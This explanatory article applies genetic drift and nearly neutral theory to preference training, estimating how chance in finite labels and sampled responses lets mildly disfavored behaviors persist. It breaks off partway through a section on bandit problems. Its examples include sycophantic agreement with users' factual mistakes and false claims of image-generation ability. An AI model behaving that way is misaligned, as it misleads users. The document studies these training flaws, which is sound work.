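# How chance and label noise in finite preference datasets can let mildly misaligned behavior persist

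## Preference training and chance in small populations

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. A developer first trains the model on a large body of text, then usually on examples of good answers, and finally on comparisons between responses. For each comparison, people, or AI models standing in for them, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response the raters picked. This stage shapes much of how a chatbot treats its users, including how readily it corrects them.

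Developers can collect only so many comparisons, and raters are not perfectly consistent. So a behavior that raters mildly dislike on the whole may still do well in the comparisons a developer happens to collect. Population genetics, which studies how gene variants spread and vanish, has a mature theory of how a slightly harmful variant can take over a small population by chance, which looks like much the same problem. Whether the theory applies to preference training depends on the details of both processes.

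### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose a user asks for a photo caption and says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, when it opened in 1889. One response gives a caption with the wrong year. The other corrects the year and then gives the caption. The mistake is harmless and the correction is a little pedantic, so only slightly more than half of raters, say 52 in 100, would prefer the correction.

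A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. The pair is informative about a behavior, such as agreeing with a user's small mistake, if only one response shows it, and m is the number of informative pairs in a dataset. The margin, δ, is the probability that raters reject the behavior minus one half, which is 0.02 in the caption example. Raters also misread and misclick, and the flip rate, ε, is the share of labels that these accidents reverse at random.

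Sycophancy is the habit of siding with the user, and developers have trouble preventing it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews earlier work in which some forms of it grew stronger after preference training. One suggested reason is that raters like agreement, but the evidence is mostly observational and often doesn't show whether the cause is the reward the model learned from, the training algorithm, or an interaction of the two. In the caption example, which is deliberately milder, raters disfavor agreement, but only slightly.

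To train on such judgments, a developer needs to turn them into numbers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe. It starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each response a hidden reward r and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

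Equal rewards give an even split. A split of 52 to 48 corresponds to a reward gap of ln(52/48), or about 0.08, and a split of 75 to 25 to a gap of about 1.1.

Nobody observes these rewards directly, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. It is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If the reward model could distinguish two responses only by whether they agree with the mistake, the best-fitting gap between their scores would be the logarithm of the ratio of votes in the dataset. That ratio depends on which raters voted and which pairs they were given, both partly matters of chance, so it may not be 52 to 48.

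The language model then practices. It produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses with high scores. Left alone, this process can push the model into odd text that scores well for bad reasons, because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the responses the trained model produces, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. The strength of the penalty is λ, which Rafailov and colleagues write as β. The training goal becomes

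average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

and this goal has an exact solution:

new probability = starting probability × exp(r/λ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. It cancels when we take the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so training multiplies the odds of the better response against the worse one by exp(gap/λ).

This calculation uses the caption example, with a gap of 0.08, and assumes that the two responses are the only ones available and that training reaches the exact solution. With λ = 0.1, the multiplier is about 2.2. A model that initially agreed with the mistake 50 percent of the time would then agree 31 percent of the time, and a model that started at 90 percent would fall to 80 percent. With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.02, the multiplier is about 55, and the two models would fall to 2 percent and 14 percent. The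 probability of agreeing never reaches zero, because the formula multiplies it by a positive number. A weaker penalty also magnifies the gap the reward model has learned, even if that gap is wrong. If the votes had come out 48 to 52 by chance, the model that started at 50 percent would rise to 69 percent with λ = 0.1 and to 98 percent with λ = 0.02.

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that, just as a reward determines the best model, a model and its starting point determine a reward. The reward for a response is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, so it needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model so that the model's implied rewards make the labels probable. Each step raises the probability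 of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the comparison with the starting model preserves the KL penalty. On language models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as reinforcement learning at sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue.

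The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens DPO to supervised learning, a similarity that matters for any comparison with biology. Standard DPO trains the model on a fixed set of labeled pairs without sampling new responses from it, whereas reinforcement learning samples new responses throughout training.

### How chance moves a population

In population genetics, drift means change caused by random sampling alone. (In everyday English the word suggests a slow movement in one direction. Drift in this sense has no direction.) The standard model of it carries the names of Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. Its simplest version concerns a haploid population, one in which each individual carries a single copy of the gene in question. There are N individuals and two variants, and one variant has a selection disadvantage s, the relative rate at which it loses ground on average.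 Each generation goes as follows:

1. Count the share x of the population that carries the harmful variant.
2. Give each carrier a weight of 1 − s as a potential parent, and everyone else a weight of 1.
3. Draw N offspring. For each one, pick a parent at random according to the weights and copy its variant. The same parent can come up many times or not at all.
4. Discard the parents and begin again with the offspring.

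Let N be 100, s be 0.01 and the two variants start level. The weights lower the harmful variant's expected share from 50 percent to 49.75, a loss of a quarter of a point. The draw of 100 offspring scatters the actual share around that figure with a standard deviation of 5 points. In any one generation, then, luck is about twenty times as large as selection. And nothing pulls the share back afterwards. If the harmful variant jumps to 56 percent, the next generation starts from 56. Sooner or later one variant reaches 100 percent, which biologists call fixation, and in this model the other cannot return. (A cousin of the model, the Moran process, replaces individuals one at a time.)

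Selection always pushes in the same direction, so its effect over t generations grows roughly in proportion to t, while random steps partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of t. In a population of 100, selection would need around 400 generations to match the typical effect of drift. But drift alone takes only about 140 generations on average to eliminate one of two variants that start out equally common, so one variant is usually lost before then. In a population of 1,000, selection matches drift after about 40 generations, while drift alone would take some 1,400 to eliminate a variant.

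Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, turned this race into a formula. Motoo Kimura treated the share as a quantity that moves continuously and at random, with a certain mean change and a certain variance per generation, and solved for the probability that it hits 100 percent before it hits zero. In the haploid case the mean change is −s·x(1 − x) and the variance is x(1 − x)/N. Only their ratio matters, and x drops out of it. For a harmful variant with starting share p, the probability of fixation is

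u(p) = (exp(2Nsp) − 1) / (exp(2Ns) − 1)

Kimura's worked example is for diploid organisms, which carry two copies of each gene, so it has 4Ns where this formula has 2Ns. Kimura notes that the general solution also covers haploids. As s shrinks to zero, u(p) approaches p, so a variant with no effect on fitness takes over the population with probability equal to its starting share.

With a starting share of one half, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(Ns)). A variant with a 1 percent disadvantage then takes over a population of 100 about 27 percent of the time. With the same disadvantage, it takes over a population of 1,000 about 0.005 percent of the time, or once in 22,000 attempts. In biology, *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* uses the formula with the same starting share to save computing time in its simulations, and compares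 populations of a hundred and a million.

The starting share also matters a great deal. A single harmful mutant among 100 individuals, with the same 1 percent disadvantage, takes over only about 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a mutant with no effect. Good variants are also usually lost when they start out rare. Pritchard (2023), in *An Owner's Guide to the Human Genome*, simulated 1,000 new mutations with a 1 percent advantage, each beginning as one copy among 10,000, and only 11 spread to the whole population. Pritchard compares them to a card counter who has favorable odds but enters the casino with so little money that an early run of bad luck ends the game.

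### Nearly neutral variants and the drift barrier

Kimura went on to argue that most change at the molecular level is neutral, caused by drift among variants that do equally well. Tomoko Ohta, a colleague in the same laboratory, thought that many of those variants were slightly harmful instead, and argued this in *Slightly deleterious mutant substitutions in evolution*, a short 1973 paper in *Nature*. Interviewed by Sridhar (2020) in *Revisiting Ohta 1973*, Ohta traced the idea to Kimura's formula, in which the probability of fixation is "continuous around zero". This means the probability falls gradually as mutations go from harmless to slightly harmful, and how harmful a mutation can be and still fix depends on the size of the population.

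This helped explain why proteins did not seem to evolve faster per year in species with short generations, as they should if molecular change were strictly neutral. Short-lived species tend to have large populations, in which fewer slightly harmful mutations spread by chance, and this partly offsets the effect of their short generations. Ohta expected criticism, so she did not show Kimura the manuscript before submitting it. Other population geneticists objected that genes would deteriorate, and that such tiny differences in fitness could not matter.

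Ohta's account became the nearly neutral theory. A variant is nearly neutral when selection on it is so weak, for the population's size, that chance largely decides the outcome. The boundary is gradual, but it is usually placed where N times s is near 1. A harmful variant that starts at one half has a 47.5 percent chance of taking over when Ns is 0.1, 27 percent when Ns is 1, about 5 percent when Ns is 3, and less than 1 percent when Ns is 5. Textbooks place the boundary at slightly different points, partly because they define s and N differently. Pritchard, writing about diploids, puts the nearly neutral range at 2Ns between −1 and 1, and shows that chance still matters outside that range. In simulations at 2Ns of plus or minus 10, some favored variants still fared worse than some harmful ones, while at plus or minus 100 chance had little visible effect.

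The N in these rules is seldom a head count. Real populations shrink and recover, and a few parents may produce most of the young. Biologists therefore use the effective population size, written Ne, which is the size of an ideal population that would drift as much as the real one. Bad years weigh heavily in it. A population that stands at 1,000 for nine generations and crashes to 10 in the tenth drifts, over the whole stretch, about as much as a steady population of 92. (Labels have a counterpart, the effective sample size, for cases where judgments are not independent.)

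Experimenters have produced the effect on purpose by starting with genetically identical lines and breeding each generation from one individual or a pair of siblings. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022), a chapter of a textbook by the geneticist Michael Lynch, reports that selection in such lines cannot remove mutations that reduce fitness by less than about 25 percent, and that growth rates slowly decline across a wide range of species. In nature, effective population size (Ne) ranges from roughly ten thousand to a billion, so a mutation that reduces fitness by one part in a million can spread by chance in some species while selection reliably removes it in others.

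Lynch concluded more broadly that drift limits how good any trait can get. Selection stops improving a trait once the benefit of the next improvement falls below about 1/Ne. In *Evolution of the mutation rate* (2010), Lynch argued that this explains why organisms copy their DNA less accurately than they could, and *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) named the limit. The main evidence comes from comparing species. In *Genetic drift, selection and the evolution of the mutation rate* (2016), Lynch, Ackerman and colleagues compared bacteria, single-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) and multicellular eukaryotes, and found that the rate of mutation in protein-coding DNA falls steadily as Ne rises. The slope on a logarithmic scale was −0.74, compared with the value of about −1 that their theory predicts.

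Not everyone accepts the explanation. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* (2021) estimated where the barrier should lie for a range of species and found actual mutation rates well above it in every one, by a factor of more than 3,000 in baker's yeast. Lynch and colleagues had allowed for some excess, since mutations that make copying worse probably arise more often than mutations that improve it, but an excess that large is hard to explain this way. A more recent review, *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (2026), accepts that the broad contrast between single-celled organisms and vertebrates fits the hypothesis but doubts that it explains the differences among vertebrates. This dispute over what sets mutation rates doesn't affect Kimura's formula or the rule that selection has little effect when s is much smaller than 1/Ne, which are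 the parts that might apply to a language model.

### Matching the terms

*Structural Drift* (2012) applied the mathematics of drift and fixation to sequential learning. No published work seems to have applied nearly neutral theory to preference data, so the following match is original. The match assumes that a response either shows the behavior or does not, and that the margin is the same for every prompt.

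| Population genetics | A fixed set of labels | Fresh responses during training |
|---|---|---|
| Variant of a gene | Behavior, such as agreeing with a small mistake | The same |
| Share of the population | Share of informative pairs in which raters chose the behavior | Probability that the model shows the behavior |
| Selection disadvantage, s | Margin, δ | Average loss of ground per update, which depends on the reward gap |
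| Population size, N | Number of informative pairs, m | Related to the number of responses per update |
| Generation | None | One update |
| Drift | Luck in the labels, once | Luck in the sampled responses, at every update |
| Fixation | None | The model in practice no longer produces the rival behavior |

The blanks in the middle column are the reason for caution. Raters label a dataset once. If their votes on the caption example happen to favor the wrong year, that error stays in the data, and a second pass over the same pairs repeats it without adding new chance errors. The appropriate calculation is therefore the one a pollster would use, which gives the probability that a majority of m votes favors the wrong answer.

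Each generation of a population is a sample drawn from the one before. Training on newly sampled responses is somewhat similar. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, describes methods that sample a group of G responses to a prompt and update the model according to how each response's reward compares with the rest of the group. Those updates change what the model will produce next time, so the effects of luck can compound, and Kimura's approach becomes relevant. However, G is not equivalent to the population size N, because offspring replace their parents completely, whereas one update usually shifts a model only a little toward the responses that happened to score well in the group.

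Putting the size of a dataset into Kimura's formula as if it were a population size would make weak preferences seem far safer from chance than they are. In a population of 1,000, a variant that starts at 50% frequency with a disadvantage of 0.01 almost never takes over, because selection acts over hundreds of generations. A dataset of 1,000 informative pairs with a margin of 0.01 is drawn only once, and the standard error of the vote share is about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the margin.

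## The view that chance in a fixed dataset can reverse a weak preference

A dataset can reverse a weak preference by chance, even if no rater is biased or careless, just as a poll of a few hundred people can show the wrong candidate ahead in a close election. A model trained on that dataset will then learn to show the disfavored behavior more often. The calculations that follow are original but use standard statistics.

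### The odds of a wrong majority

Suppose m pairs are informative about a behavior, the votes on them are independent, and each vote goes against the behavior with probability 1/2 + δ. The share of votes against it then averages 1/2 + δ, with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√m). For the majority to favor the behavior, the share has to land at least δ below its average, which is 2δ√m standard deviations. If m is large enough for the bell curve to be a good approximation,

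P(wrong majority) ≈ Φ(−2δ√m)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose that in a dataset of 60,000 preference pairs, users make a small factual mistake in about 5 percent of the prompts, and the model that wrote the responses goes along with such a mistake 5 percent of the time. For one of these prompts, the probability that one response goes along with the mistake and the other doesn't is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5 percent. About 0.5 percent of the dataset is therefore informative, so m is roughly 300. With the margin of 0.02 from the caption example, 2δ√m is 0.69, and the probability of a wrong majority is about 24 percent. The vote share among these 300 pairs has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, which is larger than the 2-point margin.

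The same formula gives the chance of a wrong majority for other margins and other numbers of informative pairs:

| Margin (δ) | m = 100 | m = 300 | m = 1,000 | m = 3,000 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 46% | 43% | 38% | 29% | 16% |
| 0.02 | 34% | 24% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.003% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 4% | 0.08% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

Random label flips shrink δ, so they move a behavior toward the top row.

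Preference datasets have a rough counterpart to the nearly neutral range in population genetics. With m informative pairs, a margin of one standard error, 1/(2√m), leaves a 16 percent chance of a wrong majority, and at smaller margins chance strongly affects the result. For 300 informative pairs, this boundary is at a margin of about 0.03. Doubling a population halves the boundary in population genetics, but halving it in a dataset, which raters label only once, takes four times as many pairs.

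### What a wrong majority does to the model

Suppose the votes on the caption example come out 52 to 48 in favor of the wrong year. An error of this size is typical, since among datasets with 300 informative pairs where the majority is wrong, the votes favor the behavior by 1.7 percentage points on average.

On the same assumptions as before, with λ = 0.1, the resulting reward gap of 0.08 multiplies the odds of the behavior by about 2.2. A model that went along with 5 percent of small mistakes before training would go along with about 10 percent afterward. If the votes had matched the raters' real preference, the rate would have dropped to about 2 percent. DPO doesn't avoid the problem by doing without a separate reward model, because it fits the same labels and has the same solution in this two-response case.

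The rise from 5 to 10 percent is far short of fixation, which needs much stronger optimization (a smaller λ). The same wrong majority would raise the behavior to 74 percent with λ = 0.02 and to more than 99 percent with λ = 0.01. A correct 52 to 48 majority with λ = 0.02 would cut the behavior from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

A behavior can also persist when most labels go against it. In about 36 percent of datasets with 300 informative pairs, the measured margin against it is below 0.01 or has the wrong sign. With λ = 0.1, a measured margin of 0.01 would lower the behavior's rate from 5 percent to 3.4 percent. A developer comparing the model before and after training might easily miss a change that small.

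Chance can shift a measured preference in either direction. It makes some mildly popular behaviors look unpopular, and in other datasets it makes a bad behavior look more unpopular than it is. Averaged over many datasets, the measured margin in this example is still 0.02 against the behavior, but a developer who trains on a single dataset may have one in which chance has reversed that margin.

### Many behaviors at once

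A 24 percent risk for one minor habit may not seem worth much worry. But a language model has a great many minor habits, and the dataset has to settle all of them. To estimate how many it gets wrong, suppose that each disfavored behavior has m informative pairs and that the margins are spread smoothly near zero, with no gap between the behaviors that raters clearly dislike and those they barely mind. Adding up the chance of a wrong majority over all the margins gives

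expected number with the wrong sign ≈ 0.2 × k / √m

where k is the number of disfavored behaviors per unit of margin close to zero. For example, 500 behaviors with margins spread evenly between 0 and 0.10 make k equal to 5,000. With 300 informative pairs for each behavior, about 58 of the 500 would come out with the wrong sign. With 1,200 pairs each, about 29 would. This is an average, so it holds even if the same pairs are informative about several behaviors.

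So halving the number of errors takes four times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much. The risk for any single behavior falls much faster. At a margin of 0.02, going from 300 pairs to 3,000 lowers the risk from 24 percent to 1.4 percent. The total number of errors falls slowly because more data only narrows the range of margins in which mistakes are likely, and under this assumption some behaviors always fall within that range.

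The remaining errors do get milder with more data. The behaviors with the wrong sign have an average margin of about 0.018 with 300 pairs each, and about 0.009 with 1,200. The sum of their margins, a crude measure of how much raters would mind, falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of pairs per behavior, so four times the data cuts it to a quarter.

How quickly errors vanish depends heavily on the assumed spread of margins. If raters had a clear view of nearly everything, few behaviors would have margins near zero and errors would soon disappear. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. They put an upper limit on how much reward a model loses by choosing the response with the highest estimated reward. The limit depends on a parameter α, between 0 and 1, that is higher when fewer prompts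 have a near-even split between the best response and a rival. If the squared error of the estimates falls a hundredfold, the limit falls by a factor of about 4.6 with no assumption about the splits. It falls by a factor of 10 when α is 1/2, which corresponds to the even spread above, and by a factor approaching 100 as α approaches 1.

### How small real margins are

The number of behaviors with margins near zero has to be measured, and the best data on small margins concern whole models rather than individual behaviors. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. Lee defines the margin in the same way, as the distance of the win rate from one half, and counts a pair of models as a near tie if the margin is at most 0.10. Of the 34 pairs with at least 200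 decisive votes, six (17.6 percent) were near ties. These near ties seem to be real, because pairs that were close after 50 votes were still close after 200 or more.

The share was 14.2 percent in a dataset of comparisons between generated images and 41 percent among models that write code, even though the people judging the code could run it. These two figures are less precise because Lee included comparisons with as few as 10 votes, and a share based on 10 votes has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

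Lee also gives a rule for how many votes a study needs to detect a margin reliably, which means with 90 percent probability at the usual 5 percent significance level:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

The median near tie on Chatbot Arena had a margin of 0.072 and so needed 506 votes. A margin of 0.02 would need about 6,600, 22 times the 300 in the example. These counts are high because they are set to rule out an even split as well as identify the preferred answer. A 90 percent chance of a correct majority takes only about 0.41/δ² votes for a margin of δ, or roughly 1,000 for a margin of 0.02. Lee's figures are optimistic in one respect, because they leave out ties. Voters typically declared a tie about 21 percent of the time in near-tie pairs, compared with 11 percent across all well-sampled pairs.

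Lee's results show that close preferences are common when people compare models, but they don't give the margin for any particular behavior, because two models differ in hundreds of ways at once and large effects can cancel. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring such margins in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, which covers seven preference datasets. They trained a small network to find recurring differences between the two responses in a pair, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how it affected the chance of winning after allowing for length.

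One of their findings closely resembles the caption example. In votes from Chatbot Arena, some responses claimed that the model could generate images when the alternative was to admit that it could not. The claim lowered the win rate by only 3 percentage points. That is the gap between responses with the claim and responses without it, so the margin from an even split is half as large, about 0.015. The difference came up in 9 percent of pairs, which would be 5,400 pairs in a dataset of 60,000. With that many pairs, the chance of a wrong majority is only 1.4 percent. If the difference came up in 0.5 percent of pairs, or 300, the chance would be 30 percent.

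Most of the effects that Movva and colleagues list are much larger. On Chatbot Arena, for instance, responses that refused a request did 31 points worse. But they chose the examples because they were interesting, so the list can't show how margins are distributed. It also doesn't support the assumption that only 0.5 percent of pairs are informative, since the rarest feature listed appears in 4 percent. However, their method would probably miss anything much rarer, because it describes each dataset with 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. The average feature is therefore active in about an eighth of the pairs. It is still unknown whether models have many habits that are both rare and only slightly disfavored.

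### Faults that raters don't notice

The remaining errors may matter even when the preference margin is small. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, argues that a near-even split can have two different causes. The responses may be about equally good ("hard because close"), or one may be much worse in a way that takes effort to see ("hard because hidden"). A subtly misleading answer is an example of the second.

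Xing's model makes a small change to the Bradley-Terry formula. The logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one response over another becomes

default tendency + attention × reward gap

where the reward gap is the one the rater would perceive after careful thought, and attention is a number that is lower when the difference is harder to notice. A reward gap of 1.1 would produce a split of 75 to 25 at an attention of 1. At an attention of 0.07 it produces the 52 to 48 of the caption example. So in a set of 300 informative pairs, a serious but hidden fault would have the same 24 percent chance of winning the vote as a trivial one. Xing proves that the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows in proportion to 1/(attention × gap)², which means that halving the raters' attention quadruples the number of labels. Without knowing the attention, nobody can tell from the votes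 alone which kind of near tie they are looking at.

Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking, even without chance. Suppose response A is best, B is second and C is worst. Raters prefer A to B and A to C by 52 to 48 each, but they prefer B to C by about 60 to 40 because the difference between those two is easy to see. The majority is right on every pair. Yet when Xing fits a single Bradley-Terry score to each response, using equal numbers of votes on each pair, B ranks above A, and collecting more votes doesn't change this, because B's clear win over C raises its score.

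Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena. About 4.2 percent of the variation in preferences was circular, meaning that no set of scores can reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 percent on average. Uneven attention would explain the excess, but so would combining voters with different tastes, as Xing acknowledges.

### Evidence from other pairs

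The 24 percent figure assumes that a behavior's own informative pairs are the only evidence about it, which is often untrue for reward models. A reward model scores responses by features that many pairs share, so it can learn about a rare behavior from common ones that resemble it. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) gives a reason to expect this to work well. The error of a learned preference generally grows with the number of attributes that might matter, divided by the number of comparisons. But people usually care about only a few attributes in a given context, and a method that uses this fact can learn from fewer comparisons.

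Suppose the reward model treats agreement with a wrong date as one case of endorsing a falsehood, and the dataset has 3,000 other pairs about endorsing falsehoods, with a margin of 0.10. Pooling them with the 300 pairs about small mistakes gives an average margin of about 0.09 over 3,300 pairs, and the chance of a wrong majority is then practically zero.

If the reward model instead treats the same behavior as a case of agreeing with the user, it pools the 300 relevant votes with 3,000 others. The user is right in most of those other pairs, and raters favor agreement by a margin of 0.10. The combined votes then favor the behavior by about 0.09. Pooling again removes the element of chance, but this time the reward model is almost certain to learn the error and reward agreement with small mistakes, whatever the 300 relevant votes happened to be.

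There is some evidence that reward models give too much weight to shared surface features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models trained on the same collection of preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used jargon, it was preferred 54.4 percent of the time, a slight imbalance. They then rewrote responses so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, and had both people and the reward models judge them. On the jargon pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Across jargon and four other features, including length and sycophancy, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. This doesn't prove that the imbalance in the training data caused the disagreement, but it is what one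 would expect if a reward model learned a weak association from one set of pairs and applied it widely.

Movva and colleagues give a similar warning about a different feature. In one dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, apparently because it was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could carry that penalty over to prompts that are about sustainability.

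Even well-chosen comparisons can't fully make up for weak preferences. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that accuracy depends on the size of the margins, measured as gaps in reward, and on what they call connectivity, roughly how well the training comparisons determine the differences that matter in later use. In simulations with 16 items, they trained the same small network on two sets of scores that ranked the items identically, but one set had its closest scores further apart. The network learned the ranking better from that set, especially when data was scarce. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity improved accuracy when the margins were large but did nothing when they were very small.

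Pooling also lets votes on one comparison decide the outcome of another. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader on Chatbot Arena. Removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough. In both, the second-place model had lost to a model ranked below fortieth, so neither vote compared the two leaders with each other. The researchers looked for the most damaging votes, so their result doesn't estimate the odds of a reversal under random sampling, but it does show that a close result in a large dataset can depend on a couple of unusual votes about other comparisons.

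The 24 percent figure therefore applies best to a behavior that resembles few others in the data, such as a quirk that appears on only one kind of prompt. Agreeing with small mistakes resembles many other behaviors, some that raters like and some that they reject, so which of these the reward model groups it with may well matter more than chance in 300 votes.

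## The view that repeated sampling during training can entrench a behavior

Reinforcement learning adds a source of chance besides the labels, because each batch of responses is a small random sample of what the model could have produced. Each update changes the model that produces the next batch, so a mildly disfavored behavior might in principle take over by chance, as a harmful genetic variant can in a small population. The likelihood depends heavily on the exact form of the update.

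The calculations below assume that the reward model is right on average, so it scores correcting a small mistake slightly higher than agreeing with it. This separates luck in sampling from luck in the labels.

### One update on a group of responses

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common form of the group-based training mentioned earlier. After a reward model or an automatic checker scores the G responses to a prompt, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the change.

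Suppose a group of eight responses to the caption prompt contains four that agree with the wrong year and four that correct it. On average, a correction earns 0.08 more reward. Suppose also that differences in writing quality give the scores a standard deviation of 1. The four agreeing responses will then have the higher average score in about 45 percent of such groups. In those groups, the update will make agreement more common because the agreeing responses happened to be better written.

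Over many groups these accidents cancel. If x is the probability that the model shows the behavior, the simplest form of update changes it on average by

mean change = −η × gap × x(1 − x)

This is the replicator equation for two types. Evolutionary theorists use it for populations in which each type's share grows or shrinks according to how its success compares with the average. The factor x(1 − x) appears because the algorithm can't compare two behaviors in a group that contains only one of them. The mean change in Kimura's model has the same form, with s in place of η × gap.

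Sampling accidents may not cancel out within a single training run, and *Rate or Fate?* explicitly compares them to genetic drift. If the model shows a behavior with probability x, the share of a group of G responses that shows it varies around x with variance x(1 − x)/G, as in a Wright-Fisher population of G individuals. The typical error in the update shrinks with the square root of G, and is separate from any mistakes by the grader. With only two behaviors, though, an uneven group isn't enough to push training in the wrong direction. If scores depended only on the behavior, the better behavior would score above the group's average in every mixed group, and chance would affect only the size of the update. Because scores also depend on other things, the direction can be wrong too.

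### A counterpart of population size

Because Kimura's formula depends only on the ratio of the mean change to the variance, the counterpart of population size follows from the variance of one update. If the other differences between responses give the scores a variance of v, and the reward gap is small by comparison, that variance is about

variance = η² × v × x(1 − x) / G

Dividing the mean change by this gives −gap × G/(ηv). In a haploid population the same ratio is −s × N. The reward gap therefore takes the place of s, and the counterpart of population size is

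N ≈ G / (ηv)

*Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (Fabbricatore and Palyulin, 2022) derives the mean change and the variance for a learner that tries one action at a time, and compares them with Kimura's equation. The formula for N is an original extension of that result to groups. The formula makes intuitive sense because a model that takes small steps is trained on many responses before its behavior changes much. Halving the learning rate therefore protects against drift as much as doubling the group does.

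With eight responses, a learning rate of 0.1 and v equal to 1, N is 80. A behavior with a disadvantage of 0.08 that starts at 50 percent then takes over in about 0.17 percent of runs. Raising the learning rate to 0.5 lowers N to 16, and the same behavior takes over in 22 percent of runs, or about 1 percent if it starts at 5 percent.

These numbers are only illustrations. The η in the formula measures how far one update moves this particular behavior, which depends on the whole network, so it is not the same as the learning rate in a training script. A real batch also contains many prompts. If 50 of them give the model a chance to agree with a small mistake, and the network responds to them all in the same way, the relevant G is 400 rather than 8. Nobody seems to have measured N for a language model.

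Fabbricatore and Palyulin's equations also contain a term that Kimura's formula leaves out. Their learner adjusts the log-odds of an action rather than its probability, which creates a small push away from both extremes that they liken to mutation. A behavior therefore never fixes permanently, and its probability keeps changing. The risk remains, however, because when the gap and the learning rate are small, the disfavored behavior is the more common one for a fraction 1/(1 + exp(Ns)) of the time in the long-run solution of their equations. This fraction equals Kimura's probability of fixation from a starting share of one half.

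The same expression gives the expected number of errors across many behaviors. Suppose every behavior starts at one half, and k disfavored behaviors fall in each unit of reward gap near zero. Adding up the probabilities gives

expected number of wrong fixations ≈ 0.69 × k / N

so quadrupling N cuts the number of errors to a quarter. In a fixed dataset, quadrupling the number of informative pairs only halves it. In the earlier example of 500 behaviors, the margins correspond to reward gaps between 0 and about 0.4. With N equal to 80, about 11 of the 500 would fix wrongly, and with N equal to 320, about 3 would.

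Errors fall faster with repeated sampling than in a fixed dataset because selection acts again at every update. But a large N only makes the model follow its reward model more closely. If the 300 votes on small mistakes favored the wrong behavior, bigger groups and smaller steps would entrench that error more reliably.

### Why ordinary updates are safer and slower

Replicator updates come from the natural policy gradient, which gives extra weight to responses that the model rarely produces. An ordinary gradient update lacks this correction. It changes the log-odds of a behavior with probability x by an amount proportional to x(1 − x), and converting log-odds to probability multiplies the change by x(1 − x) again. *Rate or Fate?* derives a mean change with this squared factor for GRPO.

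The same conversion shrinks the noise, whose variance becomes proportional to the cube of x(1 − x). (*Rate or Fate?* keeps the Wright-Fisher form for the noise here, but the variance it calculates belongs to the change in log-odds.) The ratio of mean change to variance is therefore no longer constant, and N becomes

N ≈ G / (ηv × x(1 − x))

This grows without limit as either behavior becomes rare. Chance can still push a disfavored behavior up for a while, but it weakens relative to selection as the behavior approaches 100 percent. With the settings that gave a 22 percent risk above, but with η now scaling the change in log-odds, the probability that the behavior ever climbs from 50 to 99 percent is below 1 in 100,000.

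The drawback is slow recovery. Even without bad luck, a behavior that starts at 99 percent under the same settings would need about 2,700 ordinary updates to fall to 50 percent, compared with about 115 replicator updates. The training runs in *Rate or Fate?* lasted 1,410 updates. A disfavored behavior that is nearly universal at the start of training could survive a run of that length simply because the model rarely produces anything else.

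### Committing to a worse option

Researchers have studied the same question with bandit problems. In these problems, a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and sees only the reward of the one it chose. A prompt with a few possible kinds of response is a problem of this type.

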